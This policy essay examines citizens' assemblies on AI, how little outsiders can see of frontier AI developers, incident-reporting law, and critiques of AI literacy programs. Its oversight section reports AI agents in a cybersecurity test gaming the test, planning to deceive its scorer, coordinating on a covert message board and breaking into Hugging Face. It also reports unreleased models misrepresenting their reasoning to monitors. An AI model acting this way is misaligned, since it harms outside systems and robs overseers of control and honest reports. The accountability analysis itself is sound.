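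The first was the question organizers asked. In 2023 the Commission asked 150 citizens what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds," and so assumed that Europe should develop them. The Belgian organizers likewise asked how AI should develop, and stressed that Europe was behind the United States and China.

More than 40 experts spoke to the Belgian panel, mostly from universities, consulting firms and business. Petit and Oleart found no critical voices from trade unions or digital rights groups. After members criticized AI in the early sessions, the organizers changed the speakers for the last session to "re-balance" the discussion. At the virtual worlds panel, the organizers showed a promotional video from the carmaker Renault, with no opposing view.

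Members also lacked basic information. The Belgian organizers chose not to begin with a briefing on what AI is, but they handed out a list of books and films that included *Blade Runner 2049* and books by Microsoft executives. At the last session of the virtual worlds panel, a member was still asking for a definition of the metaverse.

Of the 23 recommendations on virtual worlds, only one mentioned binding legislation and one mentioned penalties. This doesn't prove that the framing produced the result, because some citizens may want European investment in technology without any prompting, and nobody ran a comparison panel with different speakers. The Belgian panel also departed from official policy on deepfakes and human control, and Press Club Brussels describes a gap between the members' concerns and the AI Act on the environment too. But changing the speakers after members became critical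 is still hard to defend, because an organizer who corrects opinions in only one direction is no longer neutral.

Even well-meaning organizers have a lot of influence. In Liverpool the chair reduced about 80 draft principles to 22, partly over lunch, and some members did not understand how. Some of the bodies involved had feared that residents would demand a return to decisions made only by humans. The evaluators report that the positive speakers on the first day prevented this, and they do not treat this influence as a problem. In Switzerland the university's AI center organized the assembly, helped to pay for it and supplied the main expert. One of the 20 proposals asks for lasting public funding for AI research and names that university first among its examples.

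To reduce organizers' influence, sponsors can have a steering group that includes critics of the technology choose the speakers. They can also allow members to reject the question and to call their own witnesses, as the Danish panels did. Petit and Oleart want to keep assemblies but involve unions, parties and campaign groups, which could argue in public about the result and keep pressing for it after the assembly ends.

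### When governments pick what they like

Governments usually adopt some of an assembly's recommendations. In 2020 the OECD collected information on nearly 300 deliberative processes and could trace what happened to the recommendations in 55 of them. In about three-quarters of those 55 cases, authorities had adopted more than half of the recommendations. These figures probably overstate how often governments follow assemblies, because a government that ignored an assembly has little reason to keep track of its recommendations. Many of the cases were also local and dealt with questions such as how to spend a city's budget, where the sponsor could carry out the advice itself.

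National assemblies on contested subjects have more trouble influencing policy. France's climate convention of 150 citizens made 149 proposals in 2020, which President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on "without filter." He then rejected some, and ministers and parliament weakened others. The members later rated the government's use of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

The EU's panels carry no binding commitments. The European Policy Centre, a think tank in Brussels, warned that without prior agreement the EU institutions could disregard the recommendations or choose those that suited them. Consistent with that warning, Petit and Oleart found that the Commission's strategy on virtual worlds, published three months after the panel on that topic ended, mostly cited the citizens where they supported its arguments.

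Governments should have to give reasons for their responses to an assembly's recommendations, but not to accept every one. Voters cannot remove assembly members as they can ministers, and a recommendation may be unaffordable or conflict with others. A paper from the Luxembourg Chamber of Deputies (2026) suggests that organizers should plan from the outset for institutions to give reasoned responses and for committees of citizens to follow up. Ireland's four-month deadline worked in a similar way. Such rules would give an assembly part of what Bovens means by accountability. They cost very little, and none of the AI assemblies in the table had a binding version of them.

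### Assemblies on frontier AI

Hardly any assembly has dealt with the safety of the most capable models. Before the Swiss assembly, 63 percent of the people surveyed were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members asked in their preamble for limits on AI that makes decisions by itself, but none of their 20 proposals covers how developers should test frontier models or when they should stop.

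This may be partly a matter of jurisdiction. A Swiss or Belgian assembly can ask its government for a label or a new office, but the leading frontier developers are American companies. Connected by Data therefore looked at assemblies with a global reach and, as The Living Library summarizes its report, set out five options:

- a citizens' review of what AI summits and scientific reports conclude
- a free-standing worldwide assembly devoted to AI
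- linked dialogues in many different countries
- a large online process that uses technology to combine people's views
- adding AI to assemblies that are meeting on other subjects

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to give citizen deliberation a permanent place in international AI governance. It wants global deliberations to feed into official talks, and local community assemblies to shape decisions about AI where people live. Its backers include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and several organizations that run assemblies professionally and would gain work if it succeeded. Connected by Data is its interim secretariat. The campaign published a white paper around the time of the UN's AI meetings in Geneva in July 2026, followed by recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum where governments discuss the subject. In September it held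 workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

The UN dialogue can't give orders to a developer or a government. A citizens' track could put a subject on the agenda, but its recommendations would go to a body that itself only advises.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore goes further in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), arguing that an assembly could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI if it reflected humanity's diversity and was independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would answer most of Petit and Oleart's criticism, since no ministry or company would choose the question or the speakers, but it would also mean that no one was obliged to listen to the assembly. Organizers close to governments or companies can get an answer more easily, but they are also more easily tempted to steer the result.

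Kyi and colleagues propose "consent assemblies," in which randomly chosen people would decide on behalf of everyone affected whether a company may use certain data, for example to train a generative model, and on what conditions. The idea is speculative and would need to be backed by law, but it offers a way around assemblies' lack of authority, because a company would need permission before using the data.

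Something similar could work for frontier models if a legislature required it. Ordinary people are not well placed to judge whether a safety test was competent, but they can judge how much risk is acceptable in return for which benefits, a question on which experts have no special authority. An assembly could set a limit on acceptable risk in advance, and a regulator could apply it. To choose the limit sensibly, members would need to know what the tests have found so far, and most of that information belongs to the developers.

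## Can the public oversee companies that hold most of the evidence?

An AI developer has most of the evidence about its own systems, which is a problem for anyone who tries to hold it to account, including a citizens' assembly. Bovens's definition of accountability has three parts (information, questioning and consequences), and information is the weakest for frontier AI. In 2026, much of what the public learned about dangerous incidents came from a victim, outside evaluators and a state attorney general. The evaluators and the attorney general depended heavily on what the developer gave them.

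### What outsiders cannot see

AI companies' most capable models are usually available only inside the company. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some had misrepresented their reasoning to human monitors.

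Mills's sources are anonymous, so readers cannot check them. But in the replies she quotes, the companies do not dispute that the stronger models exist, and an Anthropic mathematician has used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Governments see somewhat more of the evidence. Chris Elmore, answering for the Foreign Office in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), wrote on December 3 that Britain's AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before their deployment. But developers take part voluntarily, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute. Testing before deployment also misses any model that a company uses internally and never releases.

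METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has come closest of any outside group to seeing inside a developer. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to study how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

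Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. The agreement allowed METR to report that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers know roughly how much is missing.

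Anthropic has a serious reason for withholding the pages. If they describe techniques that speed up AI research, publishing them would worsen the risk that METR was studying. That is an argument against publication, and a British parliamentary committee has tested whether it also applies to confidential disclosure. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full report in November. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepts that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and calls this a trade-off.

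Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a copy in confidence by December 11 and arguing that commercial sensitivity does not rule out showing the material to a committee. The request seems reasonable, although Anthropic might fairly ask who on the committee's staff could interpret the data and keep it secure. Commons committees can formally order papers, but the House has not fined anyone for defying it since 1666. Byrne can therefore do little more than ask good questions and embarrass a company that won't answer them.

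METR is a better watchdog than one might expect, given its dependence on the companies. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about overall risk. Anthropic then gave METR more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, citing its expectations for future models. Outsiders cannot tell whether METR's work influenced that decision.

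METR still depends on companies for access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though it made no redactions. METR takes no payment for these assessments and had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, according to METR's *Updates*, so a company could put more pressure on it by refusing access next time than through money. No law in Britain or the United States would prevent such a refusal.

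### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The incident went through nearly every stage of accountability.

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden "flag." They were supposed to work in isolation, but Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that on July 8 an agent that could not legitimately solve its task set up a message board inside OpenAI's systems. Within hours, agents using the board had worked out how the test generated its flags, which gave them a way to cheat on every task. They wrongly feared that the automatic scorer would disqualify them for cheating, so they began to look for ways to deceive it.

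The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search. One agent found login credentials for the platform and later designed a malicious upload that made the platform's server return unrelated files. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board joined in, most often to learn how the scorer worked.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble for weeks. According to his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI made the incident public on July 21.

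Explaining the attack required access that only OpenAI could give. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that Greenblatt, who works at the nonprofit Redwood Research, investigated with two METR staff members over six days on OpenAI's premises. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. According to their full report, the AI they used to analyze this material cost about $400,000, which OpenAI covered. Most of that analysis used a model that had played a small part in the attack.

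OpenAI also limited the questions. The agreement covered what the agents did and why, almost entirely for July 7 to 13. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage to security, and the quality of the company's own investigation. Also out of scope were the agents' use of unsanctioned message boards since May and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The public therefore got a detailed account of the agents' behavior but almost no independent account of the company's. Greenblatt still calls the sharing of transcripts an excellent precedent, and no developer was required to do as much.

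Politicians then asked about the company. In a letter dated September 4, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister what reporting rules covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on September 30.

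Bonta had stronger powers. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that his office opened an investigation after the attack and issued subpoenas. He alleges that OpenAI responded with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. But OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public knows that number only because Bonta put it in his complaint.

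He sued on November 16 under California's public nuisance statute and its law against unfair business practices, both much older than SB 53. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has tested the allegations yet.

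Part of Bonta's case is that OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring and secure testing were deceptive. If that argument succeeds, prosecutors will be able to enforce voluntary safety promises, making them more useful than critics assume, but companies might respond by promising less.

| Stage | Who did it | What ordinary citizens contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the attack | Hugging Face | Nothing known |
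| Explaining the agents' behavior | OpenAI and three outside investigators | Nothing known |
| Questioning the company | Attorney general, with legislators asking about the rules | Elected them |
| Imposing consequences | Attorney general has sued, court has not ruled | Elected the attorney general |

A course for the general public would not have helped anyone detect this attack, but one for people who run websites and databases might have. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents also broke into a code database, public reference websites and foreign governments' health databases, and that OpenAI and third parties have identified these attacks since July. The staff who maintain such systems are well placed to spot the next attack if they know what a swarm of AI agents looks like in their logs and whom to tell.

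### Lawsuits and resignations

Citizens' groups can also sue without an attorney general. *Claims Journal*, an insurance publication, reported in November 2026 that nonprofits including Public Citizen had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12 to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on the same unfair practices law as Bonta and cite statements by the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity.

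Their case is harder than the attorney general's because, since 2004, that law has required private plaintiffs, but not him, to show that they lost money or property. Even so, if a judge lets the suit proceed, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, which may matter more than the final ruling.

Employees know the most about AI companies, but they also take the greatest risk by speaking out. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken," according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

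A resignation is credible partly because the person gives up a job. But it usually comes with few details, since former employees remain bound by confidentiality, and it leaves the company with one fewer worried employee. Some staff have raised concerns in other ways. Bonta's complaint quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term."

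### Fire alarms and police patrols

Political scientists have long known that voters watch very little of what government does, and some have argued that oversight can work anyway. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz made the classic argument in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), which compares two ways for the US Congress to supervise federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress writes rules that let citizens and interest groups inspect an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy, and it steps in when they complain.

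McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer "fire alarm" oversight, which relies on complaints from people who are hurt, to "police patrols," in which legislators look for problems themselves. Patrols spend time on conduct that bothers nobody, and because they check only a sample, they can miss the worst cases. Fire alarms leave the searching to those who are hurt, and legislators get credit for helping them. Legislators who seemed to neglect oversight could therefore have been using a form of it that takes less of their time.

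The historian Michael Schudson applied a similar idea to voters in *The Good Citizen* (1998). He thought it unrealistic to expect people to be informed about everything, and proposed the "monitorial citizen," who scans the news for signs of trouble. He compared such citizens to parents watching small children at a swimming pool, who look idle but are ready to jump in.

The theory suits AI literacy because citizens need only a few hours of learning and occasional attention instead of constant study. It has two weaknesses. The political scientist Lance Bennett objected in 2003 that the news media constantly raise alarms over trivial things and miss serious ones. And Arthur Lupia and McCubbins showed in *Learning from Oversight* (1994) that legislators learn from an alarm only under certain conditions, such as when whoever raises it would be penalized for lying.

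AI adds a third weakness because outsiders can't notice problems with an unreleased model until it escapes, whereas people living near a polluted river can smell it. Hugging Face could raise an alarm because the agents attacked it. The agents also tampered with OpenAI's own systems, and if they had done only that, the alarm would have had to come from OpenAI or its staff. Fire alarms are therefore enough for harms that reach outsiders, but someone with legal access has to patrol inside the companies.

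### What the rules let outsiders learn

The European Union has the strongest powers on paper to monitor AI companies. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can also send the AI Office a formal alert about a model.

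California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including unreleased ones. Developers must do this every three months unless they agree on another schedule. The public cannot read these summaries. From 2027, the office will publish a yearly report of anonymized, combined information on safety incidents. Developers can also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive information from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify what they removed.

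The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of its four categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents at Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the fourth category could apply, and a company's lawyers could dispute each part of it. The Decoder reports that after the break-in, METR argued that companies should log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

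| | European Union | California | New York, from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days by type of harm, under a voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| What the public can read | Little beyond summaries of some safety documents | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, yearly totals | Safety frameworks, yearly reports from the new office |
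| Protection for whistleblowers | EU-wide directive, covering staff, contractors and job applicants | Staff whose work concerns serious safety risks | General state labor law |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

California's maximum fine is $1 million. The law treats a developer as large once its revenue reaches $500 million, so the fine is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's revenue, and publicity probably deters these companies more than the fine does.

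Whistleblower rules matter because employees are the only people who routinely see the warning signs. California requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep the person who used it informed. Its special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a hidden failure has to rely on the state's general law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking and so may not cover conduct that is dangerous but legal. The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people and lets them go to the press if official channels fail or the danger is imminent, but they must be reporting a breach of EU law.

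### What people would need to learn

If citizens mainly respond to alarms, civic literacy programs have to teach them how to recognize a credible alarm, how to choose whom to believe about it, and where to apply pressure.

Credibility matters because most alarms about any powerful industry are probably exaggerated. Suppose 10 of every 100 suspected cover-ups are real. A careful newsroom reports 8 of the real ones and wrongly reports 4 of the other 90, so two-thirds of its reports are correct. A careless newsroom also reports 8 real ones but wrongly reports 36 others, so only 18 percent of its reports are correct. If two careful newsrooms investigate separately and both report the same cover-up, the chance that it is real rises to about 97 percent. If the second merely repeats the first, the chance stays at two-thirds.

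A learner can apply this without arithmetic by asking how the source knows, what it would lose by being wrong, and whether a second report relies on separate evidence. The company's reply is also informative. When OpenAI answered Bonta's suit, Pusateri told Boone about the steps taken since the attack and did not deny that it had happened. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. A reader who notices such replies can focus on whether the company was at fault rather than whether an incident occurred.

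Deciding whom to trust is harder, because every intermediary has ties. METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access and free use of their models. Officials have ties too. Onwurah's letter also questions why Matt Clifford could take a global lobbying role at Anthropic and remain chair of ARIA, a British public agency that funds research. Learners would do better to read disclosure statements than to distrust anyone with a connection, which would leave them nobody to believe. They can check who paid, who chose the questions, who could delete passages, and whether the evaluator has ever criticized the company. METR does well on funding and willingness to criticize, but has had to compromise on who chooses the questions and who can delete passages.

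A person's options for holding AI companies to account depend on where they live. A Californian can report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services and write to the attorney general. Someone in the EU can complain to a national authority about an AI system, but complaints about the underlying models mostly have to come from companies that build on them. Americans in other states have fewer direct options, but they can ask their representatives for something specific. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, repeats the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see what METR saw. A letter asking a representative to support a subpoena for the unredacted report is better than one asking them to regulate AI, because a representative who ignores it has refused a definite request.

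This would take perhaps an hour to teach, and the list of offices would need updating every year. A program could easily test the teaching by showing learners four real alarms of differing quality and comparing their rankings with those of an untrained group.

### Training the people who act for the public

Since intermediaries do most of the oversight, a government could spend its literacy budget on them rather than on the general public. The United States has 535 members of Congress and about 7,400 state legislators, so even an expensive course for all of them would cost much less than one for the public.

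There is reasonable evidence that officials use what they learn. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini randomly invited Brazilian mayors to a short session on research showing that reminder letters increase tax payments. This raised the chance that a mayor's city adopted such letters by about 10 percentage points. In Pakistan, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen randomly assigned senior officials to training in how to judge causal evidence. Those who took it were willing to pay more for evidence from trials and revised their policy advice more in response to it. Both studies found stronger effects on action than almost any trial of public education. But a rule for frontier developers lacks the advantages of a tax reminder, which is cheap, popular with city treasurers and opposed by no industry.

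Judges may need the training most, since they will have to decide, in Bonta's suit and the nonprofits' suit, what a careful AI company would have done. An earlier program gives reason for caution. From 1976 to 1999, an American institute gave federal judges short courses in economics, funded by corporations and foundations, and close to half of the federal bench attended. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu compared judges' rulings before and after they attended and found that they used more economic language in their opinions afterward and ruled against regulatory agencies more often. A course can apparently change how judges decide cases for years, so it matters who pays for the AI training.

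There is much less evidence on training for journalists. The Pulitzer Center, an American nonprofit, has trained reporters around the world to cover AI, but it does not appear to have compared their later work with that of reporters who did not take the training. Stanford University's AI boot camps for congressional staff also seem to have no published evaluation with a control group.

Byrne knew enough to ask Anthropic for exactly the right document, so knowledge was not what he lacked. Bonta's office knew enough to issue subpoenas, but says it received very little. Training would help officials interpret what they get, but the power to compel disclosure determines whether they get anything. Where that power exists, hiring specialists may work better than training generalists. Britain's AI Security Institute employs its own technical staff, and from 1972 the US Congress had an Office of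 Technology Assessment, whose researchers studied new technologies for legislators. Few voters noticed when Congress stopped funding it in 1995 to save about $20 million a year.

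## Do literacy programs shift responsibility from companies to individuals?

Some critics object that AI literacy programs give the public a new duty to oversee AI companies, a duty that legislators, judges and regulators who take AI courses already have. They argue that a government that teaches people to check a chatbot's answers treats a fault in the product or a gap in the law as the user's failing. The critics are more suspicious because chatbot companies pay for many of the lessons.

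### The critics' case

Responsibility shifting means moving the duty to prevent a harm from those who create it or could regulate it to the individuals exposed to it. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) accuse AI companies of doing this. Their simplest example is OpenAI's disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They cite a study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45 percent of the time, and note that the assistants' confident tone makes people less inclined to check. They also criticize companion apps. Character.ai reminds users that they are not talking to a real person, but they ask why teenagers can freely use a product so misleading that it needs the reminder.

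Maitra and colleagues think courts were right to penalize lawyers for citing cases that an AI system invented, but they object to relying on users' care as the main safeguard.

Ross, Priyadharshini and colleagues make a similar point about schools in *Imaginaries of responsible Generative AI in secondary education*. They observe that definitions of AI literacy, whatever they emphasize, usually depend on what individuals know, including people with almost no power to change the system.

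Critics have made the same complaint about media literacy for years. In *Did Media Literacy Backfire?* (2017), the American researcher danah boyd argued that teaching people to doubt sources and judge everything for themselves had contributed to distrust of the institutions they might have relied on. David Buckingham, a British scholar and longtime advocate of media education, argued in *The Media Education Manifesto* (2019) that governments should not treat media literacy as a substitute for regulating media companies.

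Chater and Loewenstein (2023) make the broadest version of this argument in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, a critique of their own field, behavioral science. They distinguish individual-level solutions, which help people cope within the existing rules, from system-level solutions, which change the rules. For obesity, a calorie label is an individual-level solution and a sugar tax is a system-level one. Both researchers spent years working on individual-level solutions, but now think these bring small benefits and distract people from stronger measures. They cite a review of 126 trials run by two teams that test "nudges," small changes to things like letters, forms and default options. The average effect was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in studies published in academic journals.

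These arguments rest on three testable claims: programs give users more to do, companies use education to head off rules, and people support regulation less when they are offered an individual remedy.

### More work for users

Literacy programs do give users work to do. The US Department of Labor, for example, expects workers to check what AI tools produce for them.

If a million people each ask a chatbot one important question a day and spend two minutes checking the answer, together they spend more than 33,000 hours a day, about as much as 4,000 people working full time. A developer could probably prevent many of the errors with much less labor. But even if it halved the errors, users would still have to check, because they wouldn't know which answers were wrong. Until AI systems become very reliable, or flag their own doubtful answers, some of this work will fall on users whatever the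 law requires.

Some training doesn't prepare people for the work. Belshaw's *AI Literacy without power analysis is just compliance training* quotes James O'Hagan, who completed all five certification courses from the education company MagicSchool AI in under 15 minutes without ever using its platform. A school could show such a certificate to parents after something went wrong, although the teacher who earned it might have learned nothing. Germany advises companies to keep records of their AI training, which creates a similar temptation to use the records as a defense.

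A course cannot transfer legal liability, which courts, contracts and statutes determine, but it might change whom people blame, including themselves. In a Pew Research Center survey that Ross and colleagues cite, 78 percent of American adults trusted themselves to make the right decisions about their personal data, but 61 percent doubted that anything they did would make much difference. People who feel both responsible and powerless are unlikely to demand much of anyone else.

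### Companies and the case against rules

Chater and Loewenstein describe a pattern in several industries. Companies promote the idea that a problem comes from individual behavior. Behavioral scientists, usually with good intentions, offer to help people behave better, and governments hope that this will be cheaper than regulation. The results are disappointing, while the companies keep lobbying over the rules.

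Their main example is the oil company BP, which popularized the personal "carbon footprint" in the early 2000s, partly through an online calculator that nearly 300,000 people completed in 2004. Campaigners and government agencies then built their own calculators. The food industry has likewise emphasized personal responsibility for obesity while lobbying over food laws. Chater and Loewenstein's *The Long Push To Blame Systemic Problems On Individuals*, an excerpt from a later book, goes back to a famous American advertisement in which an actor in Native American costume paddles through a river full of trash. Companies that made disposable packaging backed the campaign behind it, Keep America Beautiful, which urged people not to litter.

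This pattern partly fits AI. OpenAI pays for teacher training and public workshops, while its president has donated to a campaign network that wants light regulation. Maitra and colleagues quote Sam Altman's testimony at a 2025 US Senate hearing, where he told lawmakers who could write rules for his company that OpenAI wants to give adults freedom and "trust them to be responsible with the tool."

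Other facts don't fit the claim that literacy programs shift responsibility from companies to individuals. Anthropic helps pay for the same teacher academy as OpenAI, but it also supported California's frontier AI law and funds a network that campaigns for stronger safeguards. In the European Union, AI literacy was itself a legal duty for companies, and the European Commission itself proposed removing it. A company asking legislators to fund lessons instead of passing a rule would be clear proof of such a shift. Maitra and colleagues cite no such request, and their argument about AI relies heavily on comparisons with climate change and social media.

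A program's effect also matters more than its funder's motive. A company can pay for a useful course for selfish reasons, and a well-meaning ministry can fund one that distracts people from regulation.

### Does an individual remedy weaken support for rules?

The best-known experiments on this question are about climate policy. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported six experiments in which people chose whether to introduce a carbon tax. Some could also choose a nudge that would enroll households in a green energy plan unless they opted out. The nudge would cut emissions far less than a carbon tax, but most people who heard about both rated them about equally effective.

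People supported the tax less when they could choose the nudge as well, or when they considered the nudge first:

| Policy and nudge | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge available, or after it |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax and green energy nudge, 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| The same, with the tax's costs emphasized | 45% | 26% |
| Carbon tax and an unrelated nudge on retirement saving | 44% | 44% |
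| Higher social security tax and a retirement nudge | 59% | 41% |
| Carbon tax and green energy nudge, graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |

Researchers call this crowding out. In the third row, a nudge on a different subject had no effect, which suggests that people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. The last row matters for AI because more than half of those graduates had held jobs influencing public policy. Public support for regulating AI is already high, so a loss of interest among officials could do more damage than one among the public.

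The final experiment tested whether explaining how little the nudge would achieve could restore support for the tax. Support for the tax was 70 percent when people considered it first and 60 percent when they considered the nudge first. When the researchers also explained the nudge's small effect, support rose to 72 percent, and people liked the nudge as much as before. In a Carnegie Mellon University announcement, Ho concluded that governments can use nudges without undermining stronger policies if they set realistic expectations.

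A later study, *Costly Distractions* (Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, 2023), is closer to AI literacy because its examples included awareness campaigns. It reports two preregistered experiments with 1,800 people on climate change, retirement savings and public health. People who learned about policies aimed at individuals were more likely than those who learned about taxes and mandates to propose individual-level policies of their own and to hold individuals responsible for solving the problem. They were also more likely to donate to an organization that educates individuals than to one that seeks reform. This is the best evidence that an educational program can change whom people hold responsible.

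Chater and Loewenstein also describe some evidence from outside the laboratory. In a study by Werfel in Japan, households randomly asked to report their energy-saving actions became less supportive of a carbon tax. According to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*, reporting one easy, unrelated action, such as recycling, did not significantly reduce support.

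Other researchers have looked for crowding out and not found it. In *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 303 people in Iran, 308 Australian students and about 625 Australian adults. In the last experiment, people rated eight individual actions, rated eight government policies or took a science quiz. The three groups then reported similar support for government climate policies and similar views on who was responsible. With roughly 200 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, the average in the carbon tax experiments, but could easily have missed one half that size.

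The findings may conflict partly because the researchers asked different kinds of questions. In the carbon tax experiments, people decided whether to adopt specific policies, and a cheap policy gave them an excuse to reject an expensive one. Ghasemi and colleagues asked people to rate their support for many policies without having to give anything up. Legislators' decisions are closer to those in the carbon tax experiments.

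*Moderating spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) found that thinking about one's own green behavior rarely reduced support for climate policy. It did so only under certain conditions, including when the policy's costs appeared to fall on individuals rather than industry. Ghasemi and colleagues add that in the same research, the effect disappeared or reversed when people reflected on how their actions expressed their values.

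Rules for frontier developers impose direct costs on only a few companies, so literacy programs should crowd out public support for them less than for a carbon tax. The effect could grow if companies persuaded people that the rules would raise prices or take away tools they like. The closest evidence on AI comes from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's British experiment, but it tested disclosing a chatbot's instructions rather than offering a course.

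Researchers could easily test this directly. They could tell a random half of participants that the government is offering everyone a free AI course, then ask all participants whether they support mandatory safety tests for AI developers. They would need about 1,400 people in each group to detect a fall in support from 70 to 65 percent. They should also run the test on legislative staff, who have less attention to spare.

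### The lesson of financial education

Governments taught people about money long before they taught them about AI, so financial education offers the longest record for comparison. More than sixty countries have adopted or planned programs, and researchers have run dozens of trials.

In *Against Financial Literacy Education* (Willis, 2008), the legal scholar Lauren Willis argued that American policymakers had let companies sell increasingly complicated loans and investments, and had turned to education to help buyers cope. She argued that this approach put the blame on buyers who got into trouble and deflected calls for regulation. She also thought it inefficient, because people don't generally act as their own doctors or lawyers and should not have to become their own financial experts.

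Her later essay, *Finance-Informed Citizens, Citizen-Informed Finance* (2017), repeats her reasons for doubting that education can work. Financial products change faster than lessons can, and most are too complex for non-specialists. People take out a mortgage too rarely to learn from experience, and lenders have more persuasive power than teachers. Most of this applies to AI, except that many people use chatbots every day and could learn from the mistakes they notice.

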